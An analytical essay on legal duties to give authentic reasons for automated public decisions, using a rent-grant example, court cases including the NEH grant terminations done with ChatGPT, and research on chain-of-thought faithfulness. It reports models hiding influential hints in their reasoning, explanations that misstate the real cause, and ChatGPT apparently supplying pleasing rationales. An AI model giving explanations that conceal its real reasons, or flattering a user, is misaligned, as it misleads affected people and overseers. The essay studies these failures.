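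According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court held that the decision to ask the question violated neither the constitutional clause on the census nor the Census Act, but sent the matter back to the agency because the evidence didn't match the explanation. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the stated rationale was "reasonable and reasonably explained" but failed because Ross had contrived it. The case is important for language models because it shows that an explanation can be sufficient and given at the right time, yet still be unlawful.

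The Court argued that the duty to explain exists so that agencies give "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can scrutinise, as Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* reports. It reasoned that judicial review would be an empty ritual if judges accepted invented reasons.

The vote was 5 to 4, and the ruling is narrow. Courts normally look behind an agency's formal reasons only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, an exception set out in the 1971 Overton Park case. According to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the dissenting justices feared that the Court had opened the way to challenges based purely on pretext. The majority also accepted that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated reasons. Officials often have political motives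 too, and these alone don't make their legal grounds false.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

European data protection law offers a more direct way to learn the real grounds for a decision, because nobody has to prove bad faith. The main authority is Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. According to the full judgment, on the legal database BAILII, a mobile phone company refused an applicant, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated CK as not creditworthy.

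After losing the contract because of a bad credit rating, CK asked for an explanation. The firm supplied a score and stated that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score showed very good credit standing. A court in Vienna, which had to enforce CK's right to information, saw clear signs that the firm's information was factually wrong. The firm seemed to have explained a different rating from the one that lost CK the contract.

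The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The court reasoned that the article serves people's right to contest a decision based solely on automated processing, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision. If the actual profiling result differed from the one CK received, the firm had to explain how it obtained the actual result. The explanation must be authentic, so a false account fails whether it is a lie, a mistake or the product of a language model.

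A firm could explain an automated decision by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment. Disclosing the algorithm doesn't satisfy the duty to explain. The Court rejected both a complex mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough for the person who has to use it. The firm must still meet this duty when its system is complex.

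For the rent grant, this means the city needs to give an account that is both correct and short. It can't hand over the model's weights, because no applicant could read them, and it can't send a readable letter about the arrears if the model applied some other principle. The judgment doesn't deal with the possibility that no correct and short account exists.

The Court also said little about how anyone should check an explanation. The Vienna court had pointed out that the right would be useless if firms could supply false information undetected. Its expert proposed giving CK a list of the firm's other scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could compare them. The Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal, and its answer gives no general right to verify the explanation. It did rule that a firm pleading trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the protected information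 to the data protection authority or a court, so that an independent body decides how much the person may see.

### When an official signs what a model recommends

Many public bodies will have an official approve a model's recommendation. In the United Kingdom, the safeguards of Article 22C then do not apply if the official's involvement is meaningful, even if the model strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes to fill this gap with a duty from the 1970s Tameside case.

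A newly elected council in Tameside dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. It had little time left to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not informed himself adequately because he had not found out whether the council could make a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

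Courts have since kept the duty to inquire modest. In Plantagenet Alliance (2014), the High Court held that the public body mainly decides what to investigate and how far. It does not breach the duty merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Balajigari (2019) adds that officials with wide discretion particularly need the relevant information.

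Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI system may have to inquire into the system as well as the case. If the AI materially influences the decision, the official should examine whether the system is suitable and reliable. How closely they examine it should depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the lenient standard of review is strict enough for AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because facts about the system's reliability become central to a rational decision once an official relies on it.

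No court ruling that Huq cites has gone this far, although Sales similarly suggested a year earlier that public bodies should have to examine the risk of bias in the systems they choose. The proposal fits the original case well, because a clerk who approves refusals without knowing how often the model gets documents wrong resembles the minister who never asked whether the council could manage without the teachers.

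The duty would do less for authenticity. A city that had measured the model's accuracy on a few hundred old files would have a good defence even if it had never tried changing the spelling, because a court wouldn't find it irrational to stop there. The duty also concerns the information the official has, so it wouldn't require the city to give any applicant a faithful explanation.

### The double standard argument

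Authenticity may look like an unfair demand to make of a machine, since nobody checks whether a clerk's stated reason was the real one. The argument against such a double standard has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Courts judge officials by the reasons they state and rarely examine what went on in their minds.
2. Officials confabulate like everyone else, so some of their sincere reasons are not the real causes of their decisions.
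3. The law puts up with this in officials, so a machine should also owe only a good justification.

Courts generally avoid questioning officials about how they reached a decision. In United States v. Morgan (1941), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards were challenging a cap on their fees, and their lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he had studied the record. The Supreme Court said that he should never have faced these questions, any more than a judge should. English courts rarely hear oral evidence when they review a decision, as Sales notes. But they expect candour, so a public body must give the court its reasoning even where this damages its case. Both legal systems therefore presume that the stated reason is the real one and make that presumption hard to rebut, but the real reason still matters in both.

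The case for such a strong presumption is also weaker for software. If ministers had to testify about every decision, they would have less time to govern and might become guarded with their advisers. Running a file through a model again has neither effect. It can also reveal more than questioning a person would. If the city has kept the right version of the model, an expert can correct the spelling in an application and have the model decide it afresh, whereas no court can make a clerk forget the original. However, Sales expects courts to need expert evidence on how algorithms work, perhaps with cross-examination, and warns of the time and expense.

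The psychology experiments showed that the premise about confabulation is true, and a clerk might well refuse an application because of its spelling and sincerely blame the arrears. The usual reply is that a supervisor can question the clerk and hold the clerk responsible, and the point about responsibility is the stronger one. A clerk who doesn't know the real cause will probably repeat the wrong one when questioned. But clerks can face discipline for careless work, and most will want to avoid having their decisions overturned. A language model has nothing to lose, so some official has to answer for its decisions, and that official may know only what is in the letter. This is the situation in which Sales would have courts be most careful about reasons supplied later.

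The conclusion also depends on treating what the law fails to detect as something it permits. Pretext is unlawful for officials whenever someone can prove it. English law goes further, because a public body can act unlawfully by taking an irrelevant matter into account even if it is sincere. If spelling tipped the clerk's decision, the refusal was unlawful from the start, even though the applicant had no way to show it. A machine treated the same way as the clerk would therefore also need its real reason to be lawful.

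It is harder for an institution than for a person to claim that it gave a reason sincerely. The Department of Commerce ruling condemned a contrived reason, which suggests that somebody knew it was not the real one. When a language model writes a letter that misstates the reasons for a decision, perhaps nobody at the city knows. But if the city's own tests then show that spelling affects the results, and it keeps sending the same letters, it can no longer claim to believe them. Its position is closer to the Secretary's than to the confabulating clerk's.

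Scale is another reason to ask more of a model. Suppose the city divides 20,000 applications a year equally among 40 clerks. One application in ten is badly spelled, and one clerk wrongly refuses 4% of those because of the spelling. That clerk sees 50 such applications and wrongly refuses 2. A model with the same flaw would decide all 2,000 badly spelled applications and wrongly refuse 80. Each of those 80 applicants would get a reasonable-looking letter and face the same flaw if they applied again, while an applicant wrongly refused by the clerk might get a different clerk next time. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says more generally that harms from AI may occur on a huge scale and very quickly.

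The comparison assumes that the other 39 clerks don't share the prejudice. If they all did, the 40 clerks together would also wrongly refuse 80 people. Scale also has advantages, since a pattern across 2,000 files is easier to find than one across 50, and the city can correct it in one place. Scale is mainly a reason to test the whole system, and a better letter to each applicant can't replace that testing.

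The courts are poorly equipped to examine a group of claims about the same algorithm. Sales points out that the English Administrative Court has no formal process for doing so, and worries that a claimant might have to prove the entire system flawed. Once there are signs of a systemic problem, he would shift the burden to the public body to explain how the system works and what results it produces, because it holds the information.

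The double standard argument is right that a machine should not face a stricter rule than an official about what counts as a lawful reason. Its mistake is to count the trust that courts place in officials as part of that rule. Courts presume that officials act on their stated reasons partly because courts can seldom check. They can often check whether a model did, so it seems fair to require the city to produce evidence of this, even though a court would take a clerk's word for it.

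### The rent grant refusal under each demand

The city's letter gives one reason, that the arrears are not documented. This may be insufficient, because the applicant did send a document, the photographed reminder. Whether it counts is the main point in dispute, and the letter doesn't explain how the city resolved it. One more sentence would probably fix this, such as "A photograph of a landlord's letter does not prove a debt." But a language model could add that sentence to every refusal, whether or not the photograph influenced the decision.

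Timing isn't a problem for the city, because it gave its reason in the original letter. If it gave a new reason in court, such as that the applicant's income was wrong after all, an English court following Ermakov would probably refuse to hear it. The same rule wouldn't stop the applicant from using the engineers' finding about the spelling, because the applicant would be attacking the stated reason, not trying to save the decision with a new one.

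Whether the stated reason is authentic depends on what else the model responded to. Suppose it would have approved the badly spelled application if a bank statement had come with it. Then the weak document and the spelling both contributed to the refusal, and the stated reason is true but incomplete. An American court might leave the refusal alone, because unstated reasons don't by themselves invalidate a stated one. An English court would have stronger grounds to quash it, because the spelling was irrelevant and changed the result. If no human was really involved in the decision, the applicant could demand under the GDPR to know the principles actually applied, including the effect of the spelling.

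All of this depends on someone finding out that the spelling affected the decision. The applicant has one letter, no access to the model and, in England, at most three months to bring a claim unless a court extends the time. The duty of candour helps only if the city knows this, and a city that never tested for the effect of spelling could repeat its original reason in good faith.

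## A court examines reasons written by ChatGPT

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients lost grants worth a total of over 100 million dollars from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency. For many of the grants, the reason on file was a sentence written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The people affected found this out because a judge made the government hand over its files. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, though the quality of ChatGPT's sentences mattered less than one might expect.

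### The prompt and its answers

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related themes as high, medium, low or "N/A". In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young employees of DOGE, the new White House body for cutting spending, took over the review. Neither had experience of government, grant administration or judging work in the humanities. Fox wanted to find more grants to terminate, so he gave ChatGPT the ones that staff had marked "N/A".

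Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet, with the same instruction each time. It began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to "respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and continuing with a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

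This prompt was likely to produce weak reasons. With enough effort, almost any project can be said to relate "at all" to diversity, and 120 characters leave room for about twenty words. ChatGPT also had to give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the verdict.

One project aimed to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not in the Hebrew Bible. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because it would provide insight into "Jewish thought from two thousand years ago". Another was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", and added "#DEI". Nothing in that explanation concerns diversity, equity or inclusion, and the answer, at nearly 180 characters, also exceeded the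 length limit. ChatGPT classified a whaling museum's planned pavilion as DEI because it would be "inclusive", a word from the museum's own description.

McMahon guessed that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for termination, and had supplied them to please him. That would explain the plastics answer, but so would the low standard set in the prompt. The whaling answer may just be a response to the word "inclusive".

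### What the acting chairman knew

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale", and sent it to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald later testified that he had not known Fox used ChatGPT, and that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some rationales were inadequate or made no sense. In one, ChatGPT had described a project to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

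He had noticed the problem at the time and wrote to Fox on 1 April that DOGE should spare any project whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived, including those for editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

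These figures make it hard to say how much difference a "Yes" from ChatGPT made. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE terminated solely because its process had marked them as DEI. That leaves several hundred terminated on some other or additional basis. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh had already sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". If nearly all the grants were going to be terminated anyway, many of ChatGPT's explanations may have justified an outcome that DOGE wanted before it prompted ChatGPT.

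The grantees never received these sentences. They got a form letter, addressed to "Dear NEH Grantee", which stated that the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that it failed to comply with the grant agreement. The letter cited an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy and did not mention DEI. DOGE staff wrote it and typed McDonald's signature. Nobody had found that individual grantees had broken their agreements. A grantee who contested the letter would therefore have been arguing against reasons that played little or no part in the selection.

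### How the prompt came to light

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision, the agency normally has to file its administrative record, the material its decision-makers considered. The government filed 27 documents, all from the NEH. On 18 December 2025 McMahon held that this was not the whole record. The filing contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination", and it didn't show who had applied any criteria or what information they had used. Without that material she could not apply State Farm's test of a rational link between evidence and result. Under Chenery, she also could not rely on explanations the government might come up with later.

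She therefore allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. Four days later, in an order in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2025) described the record as "far from complete" and found that the government had not reviewed the relevant files in good faith. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. These and the testimony revealed the keyword searches, the use of ChatGPT and the extent of DOGE's control. None of this had been in the original record, which the government had wrongly presented to the court as complete.

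A plaintiff with one small grant and a complaint about poor reasoning would have found it much harder to obtain the prompt. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case history with the court's docket, the government had argued that the lawsuit should stay within the administrative record. McMahon disagreed in September 2025 because the suit was mainly about free speech, and discovery is "entirely appropriate" in such a case. The plaintiffs also included national organisations with experienced lawyers.

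### The grounds of the judgment

The final judgment rests on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government can decide what message it wants to pay for when it speaks for itself. NEH grants support the speech of private scholars and institutions, however, and the First Amendment does not allow officials to withdraw such support because they dislike a viewpoint. McMahon held that DOGE had done so.
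- **Equal protection.** As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises this part, DOGE classified grants by race, sex, religion and similar traits, without a rational connection to any legitimate government interest.
- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave authority over the grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions, and McDonald's name on the letters did not change that.

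The judgment does not hold that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", the phrase American law uses for decisions without adequate reasoning, although the plaintiffs had argued this under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) had issued a temporary order because the plaintiffs were likely to succeed under both the First Amendment and that Act. But the court based its finding under the Act on the constitutional violation, and it ruled before anyone in court knew about ChatGPT.

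In May 2026 McMahon left the claim under the Act undecided. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had suggested that such challenges to lost grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The Authors Guild and its fellow plaintiffs conceded that these orders appeared to rule out their claim in McMahon's court. She saw no need to decide it, since they had won on other grounds and the claim would have brought them nothing more. Her judgment, the best known on reasons written by a language model, therefore doesn't settle whether those reasons were adequate.

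McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, lists equal protection among the questions before the appeals court on its page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The free speech ground may also be open to attack. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges of another appeals court seemed doubtful that cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination. Those grants came from a different programme, so this is only a weak hint of what the Second Circuit will do. If only the finding on authority survived, the grantees would still have won, but on a ground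 unrelated to reasons.

### Would better sentences have survived?

Suppose all of ChatGPT's rationales had been better written, while the prompt and whatever made it answer "Yes" stayed the same. For the ancient manuscripts, it might have answered, "Yes. It recovers texts the biblical canon excluded, widening whose religious traditions scholars study." This answer is 103 characters long, fits the project description and makes a recognisable case for a link to DEI.

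The finding on authority wouldn't change, because it depends on who decided. But it wouldn't hold if McDonald had run the prompt himself and made his own decisions from the answers.

Ending grants for the better set of reasons would also still violate free speech, and the violation might be easier to prove. McMahon wrote that what mattered was DOGE's aim of eliminating grants for ideas it thought they contained, not whether the classifications were coherent. A clear account of how a project promotes diversity would have been better evidence of that aim than a muddled sentence about plastics. The same applies to equal protection wherever the rationale named a religion or a sex as the ground. The government tried to blame any viewpoint discrimination on ChatGPT, but McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". Fox had called the answers an "intermediary step", yet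 neither he nor the government could name any grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

These two constitutional grounds succeeded because the forbidden criterion was in the prompt. If Fox had instead asked whether each project had low scholarly value, which is a lawful question, ChatGPT might still have marked down projects on Jewish women because of their subject, but explained the low marks by citing narrow methods and small audiences. A judge reading those answers would have seen ordinary academic criticism.

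Better writing most directly defeats the demand for sufficient reasons. The plastics rationale would probably fail State Farm's test on its face because it states no connection between the project and DEI, while the improved sentence about the manuscripts states one. A court could still object that DOGE looked only at short descriptions and ignored the applications and expert reviews. But it would learn this from testimony about the process, since the sentence doesn't reveal what its author had read.

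Timing would not have been a problem for either set, because the rationales were in the spreadsheets before the letters went out. Good rationales might even have made discovery harder to get. The lack of a contemporaneous explanation was a central reason for the December order, and the record would have contained one if the government had filed a spreadsheet with a sensible sentence for every grant. The plaintiffs could still have argued that the record must include everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, and therefore the prompt. They also had signs of DOGE's involvement and a free speech claim. In a routine benefits case with none of these, a judge might well have accepted the spreadsheet.

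The poor writing also helped inside the agency. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some made no sense, and he objected. He would have had much less to object to in the better set. DOGE ignored him, so his objection made no difference to the grantees, but in most public bodies the person who signs the letters can stop them.

The remaining question is whether the stated link to DEI had anything to do with ChatGPT's "Yes", and only a demand for authentic reasons would address it. McMahon did not have to answer it. She compared the rationales with the project descriptions and found many of them absurd, which was enough to show that nobody had reviewed them properly. That method can't detect a sensible rationale that misstates why ChatGPT answered "Yes". McMahon did examine whether the officials' own reasons were authentic, drawing on the Department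 of Commerce ruling against contrived explanations, but for that she had emails, testimony and DOGE's public announcement that it was cancelling DEI grants.

The refusal of the rent grant resembles the better set of sentences. The city has the authority to decide, and its rule about documented arrears is lawful. Spelling is not a viewpoint, and it would raise an equal protection question only if it stood in for something like national origin. The applicant therefore probably could not use any of the three grounds that won the humanities case, and would have to show that the model's stated reason did not produce the refusal, which the humanities grantees never had to prove.

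## Whether a model's own account predicts and causes its decisions

To win, the rent applicant would have to show that something other than undocumented arrears led the model to refuse the grant. Several existing tests of self-explanations could help, and most only require running the model again on altered inputs. Some measure whether an explanation predicts how the model will decide related cases, and others measure whether the written reasoning causes the decision. Both matter, because an explanation can predict decisions without causing them. Even when a chain of thought does cause a decision, it can omit whatever shaped the reasoning itself.

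### Planting a hint

The best-known test is to add something to the input that should make no difference, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Suppose the city takes 200 files that the model has approved and adds the note "The district manager thinks we should refuse this" to each. The model now refuses 40 of them. Only these 40 count, because the decision didn't change in the others. If the model's explanation mentions the note in 10 of the 40, the disclosure rate is 25%.

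Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test widely known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin's team steered models towards particular answers by, for example, labelling the answers in a pattern of positions or attributing an answer to an expert. The models changed their answers but did not mention the cause in their chains of thought.

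In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that an explanation is complete. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

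Young ran a larger version on 12 reasoning models, nearly all with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. One hint, which only reordered the options, rarely worked. The other five did so 10,276 times, and another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also depended on the hint:

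| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models disclosed least often the two hints that a public office is most likely to produce. A case file often records an earlier refusal and may well contain a supervisor's opinion.

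Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words about the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that the prompt asked for one option in a multiple-choice test, and a short final answer may contain few reasons of any kind. Under either explanation, the gap matters for the rent grant, because the applicant receives the final letter and would not normally see the chain of thought.

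All these percentages are rough. A second way of classifying the same answers put overall disclosure at 82.6%, compared with 69.7% in the main analysis. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A city couldn't assume that a published rate holds for its own files.

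Planted hints may also be a poor test for strong models, which follow them less often and so leave little to measure, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's statement, made about its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The models Young tested still followed 20% to 45% of the hints on average, but those hints were blunt.

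Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without any hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard test questions. One sign is that a model answers "yes" to two questions when both answers can't be true, and gives a different argument for each. Reasoning models did this less often than other models but were not entirely faithful.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

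Researchers test whether a chain of thought affects the verdict by altering the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In separate tests, they inserted mistakes, reworded the text, or replaced all of it with dots.

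In one example, the model's written reasoning clearly determined its answer. The question said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the false figure, arrived at 6% and picked a wrong option.

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without writing any reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. This fits the later finding by Cox and colleagues that a model's answer to an easy question is often fixed before it starts writing. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and writing dots in its place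 brought no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from the content of the reasoning and not from a code hidden in its wording or from extra computing time.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models reasoned less faithfully on most of their tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this conclusion rested on a single family of models. Young instead measured whether models disclosed hints, and found that size made no clear difference.

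The city could run the same experiment on the rent grant by deleting the reasoning about arrears and asking the model for its verdict again. If the model still refused every time, it didn't need the written reasoning to reach its decision. But arrears could still be the true reason for the refusal, just as a reason written after the verdict can be true.

Reasoning can also cause a verdict without revealing what shaped the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use this point to defend chains of thought against the hint test. They argue that any short text must leave out most of a model's computation, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but not unfaithful.

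They support this by splitting a hint's effect into two parts. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of refusing a rent application. The researchers add the district manager's note but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and the chance of refusal rises to 45%. The note's direct effect is 25 percentage points. Then they remove the note and insert the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the chance rises from 20% to 50%, the note has an indirect effect of 30 points through the reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the note.

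In three small models, a hint about a professor's opinion clearly influenced answers through the chain of thought on every set of questions, although the reasoning did not disclose the hint. The pattern was less uniform in larger models. When the hint was an answer hidden in the metadata, Qwen 3 32B's reasoning made it less likely to give that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had models explain the same answer many times. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, while the two other small models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference in these models when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, so the researchers repeated two other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. They got the same results.

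Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss chains of thought as empty, but it does little to help the applicant. If the manager's note leads the model to write a strict argument about documents, and that argument leads to the refusal, the applicant learns nothing about the note. The applicant would need to know about an irrelevant influence that changed the result, and has only the city's one letter to learn it from, not 16.

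### Changing the facts in the file

Another way to test an explanation is to change the facts it cites, and the facts it omits, and see which changes alter the decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified as a nurse. The candidates were a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

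The researchers turned this idea into a score. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The score then combines two measurements for each concept:

- its causal effect, which is how much the distribution of the model's answers shifts when the concept changes (they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ)
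- its explanation-implied effect, which is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason

Faithfulness is the correlation, across all concepts in a question, between how much a concept matters and how often explanations cite it. It is close to 1 if explanations most often cite the concepts that matter most, and negative if they most often cite those that matter least.

On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. Each result rests on only 30 questions, and the margins of error are wide. GPT-4o's score on the bias questions, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86.

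One question in Matton and colleagues' study described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined because the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), and never their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). Matton and colleagues think that safety training made the model cautious whenever a question mentioned social status. This caution was harmless, or even good, but the explanations still gave the wrong reason for the answers.

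This test would suit the spelling case because it doesn't rely on the model to disclose anything. But as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, models respond to trivial changes in the text and may answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed decision proves little. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version for this reason. The city could do the same with the original application, a copy with corrected spelling, and a copy with only the line spacing changed. If the model refused the original 90% of the time, the corrected copy 20% and the respaced copy 88%, that would point strongly to the spelling.

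The city could ask the model what would have led to a different decision, instead of changing the facts itself. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models answer this question correctly. In one task, seven models predicted whether someone earns over 50,000 dollars, based only on age and education. The researchers ran all 1,920 possible combinations. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, so they knew exactly where each model's decisions changed.

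They then asked the models to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. A good answer is valid, meaning the prediction does change, and minimal, meaning no smaller alteration would change it. When the request did not mention the size of the change, the models' answers were nearly always valid but far too large. To raise its price prediction for a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest possible house, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models often made changes that were too small, and the average share of valid answers on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimal change in more than 32% of cases on any task.

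In the rent case, the model might describe a larger change than necessary, such as "We would have approved the grant if you had no income and a court order confirming your arrears." This is probably true, but it's useless to someone with an income of 1,340 euros a month. The model might also ask for too small a change, such as "Please send a sharper photograph", and refuse again after the applicant sends one.

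Random variation could not explain Llama 3.3 70B's failures, since 91% of its invalid answers stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the task. The reasoning models could also measure the size of a change correctly. But Mayne and colleagues found no attempt by one of these models to predict its own behaviour in 30 of its chains of thought. The model treated the question as one about some external system. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

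Such answers are at least easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered file. For this reason, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues are more optimistic about them in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024). The small models they tested on classifying food recalls and film reviews often produced valid alterations close to the original text. The researchers still advise checking each alteration.

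### Predicting decisions from explanations

The strongest evidence for self-explanations concerns simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's decisions on related cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation reveals the model's criteria, and so should help an observer predict those decisions.

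The test works as follows. A model decides a case and explains its decision. An observer, in practice another language model, sees the case, the decision and a second case that differs slightly. It predicts how the first model will decide the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare both predictions with the actual decision. Their measure, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

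gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose an observer predicts 140 of 200 related cases correctly without explanations and 160 with them. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and errors fall from 60 to 40, so the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the observer overall.

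Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Most cases came from real data on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and personal income. Five models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Explanations helped the observers with every model tested, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The result held when the researchers changed the observers or the prompts, and when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

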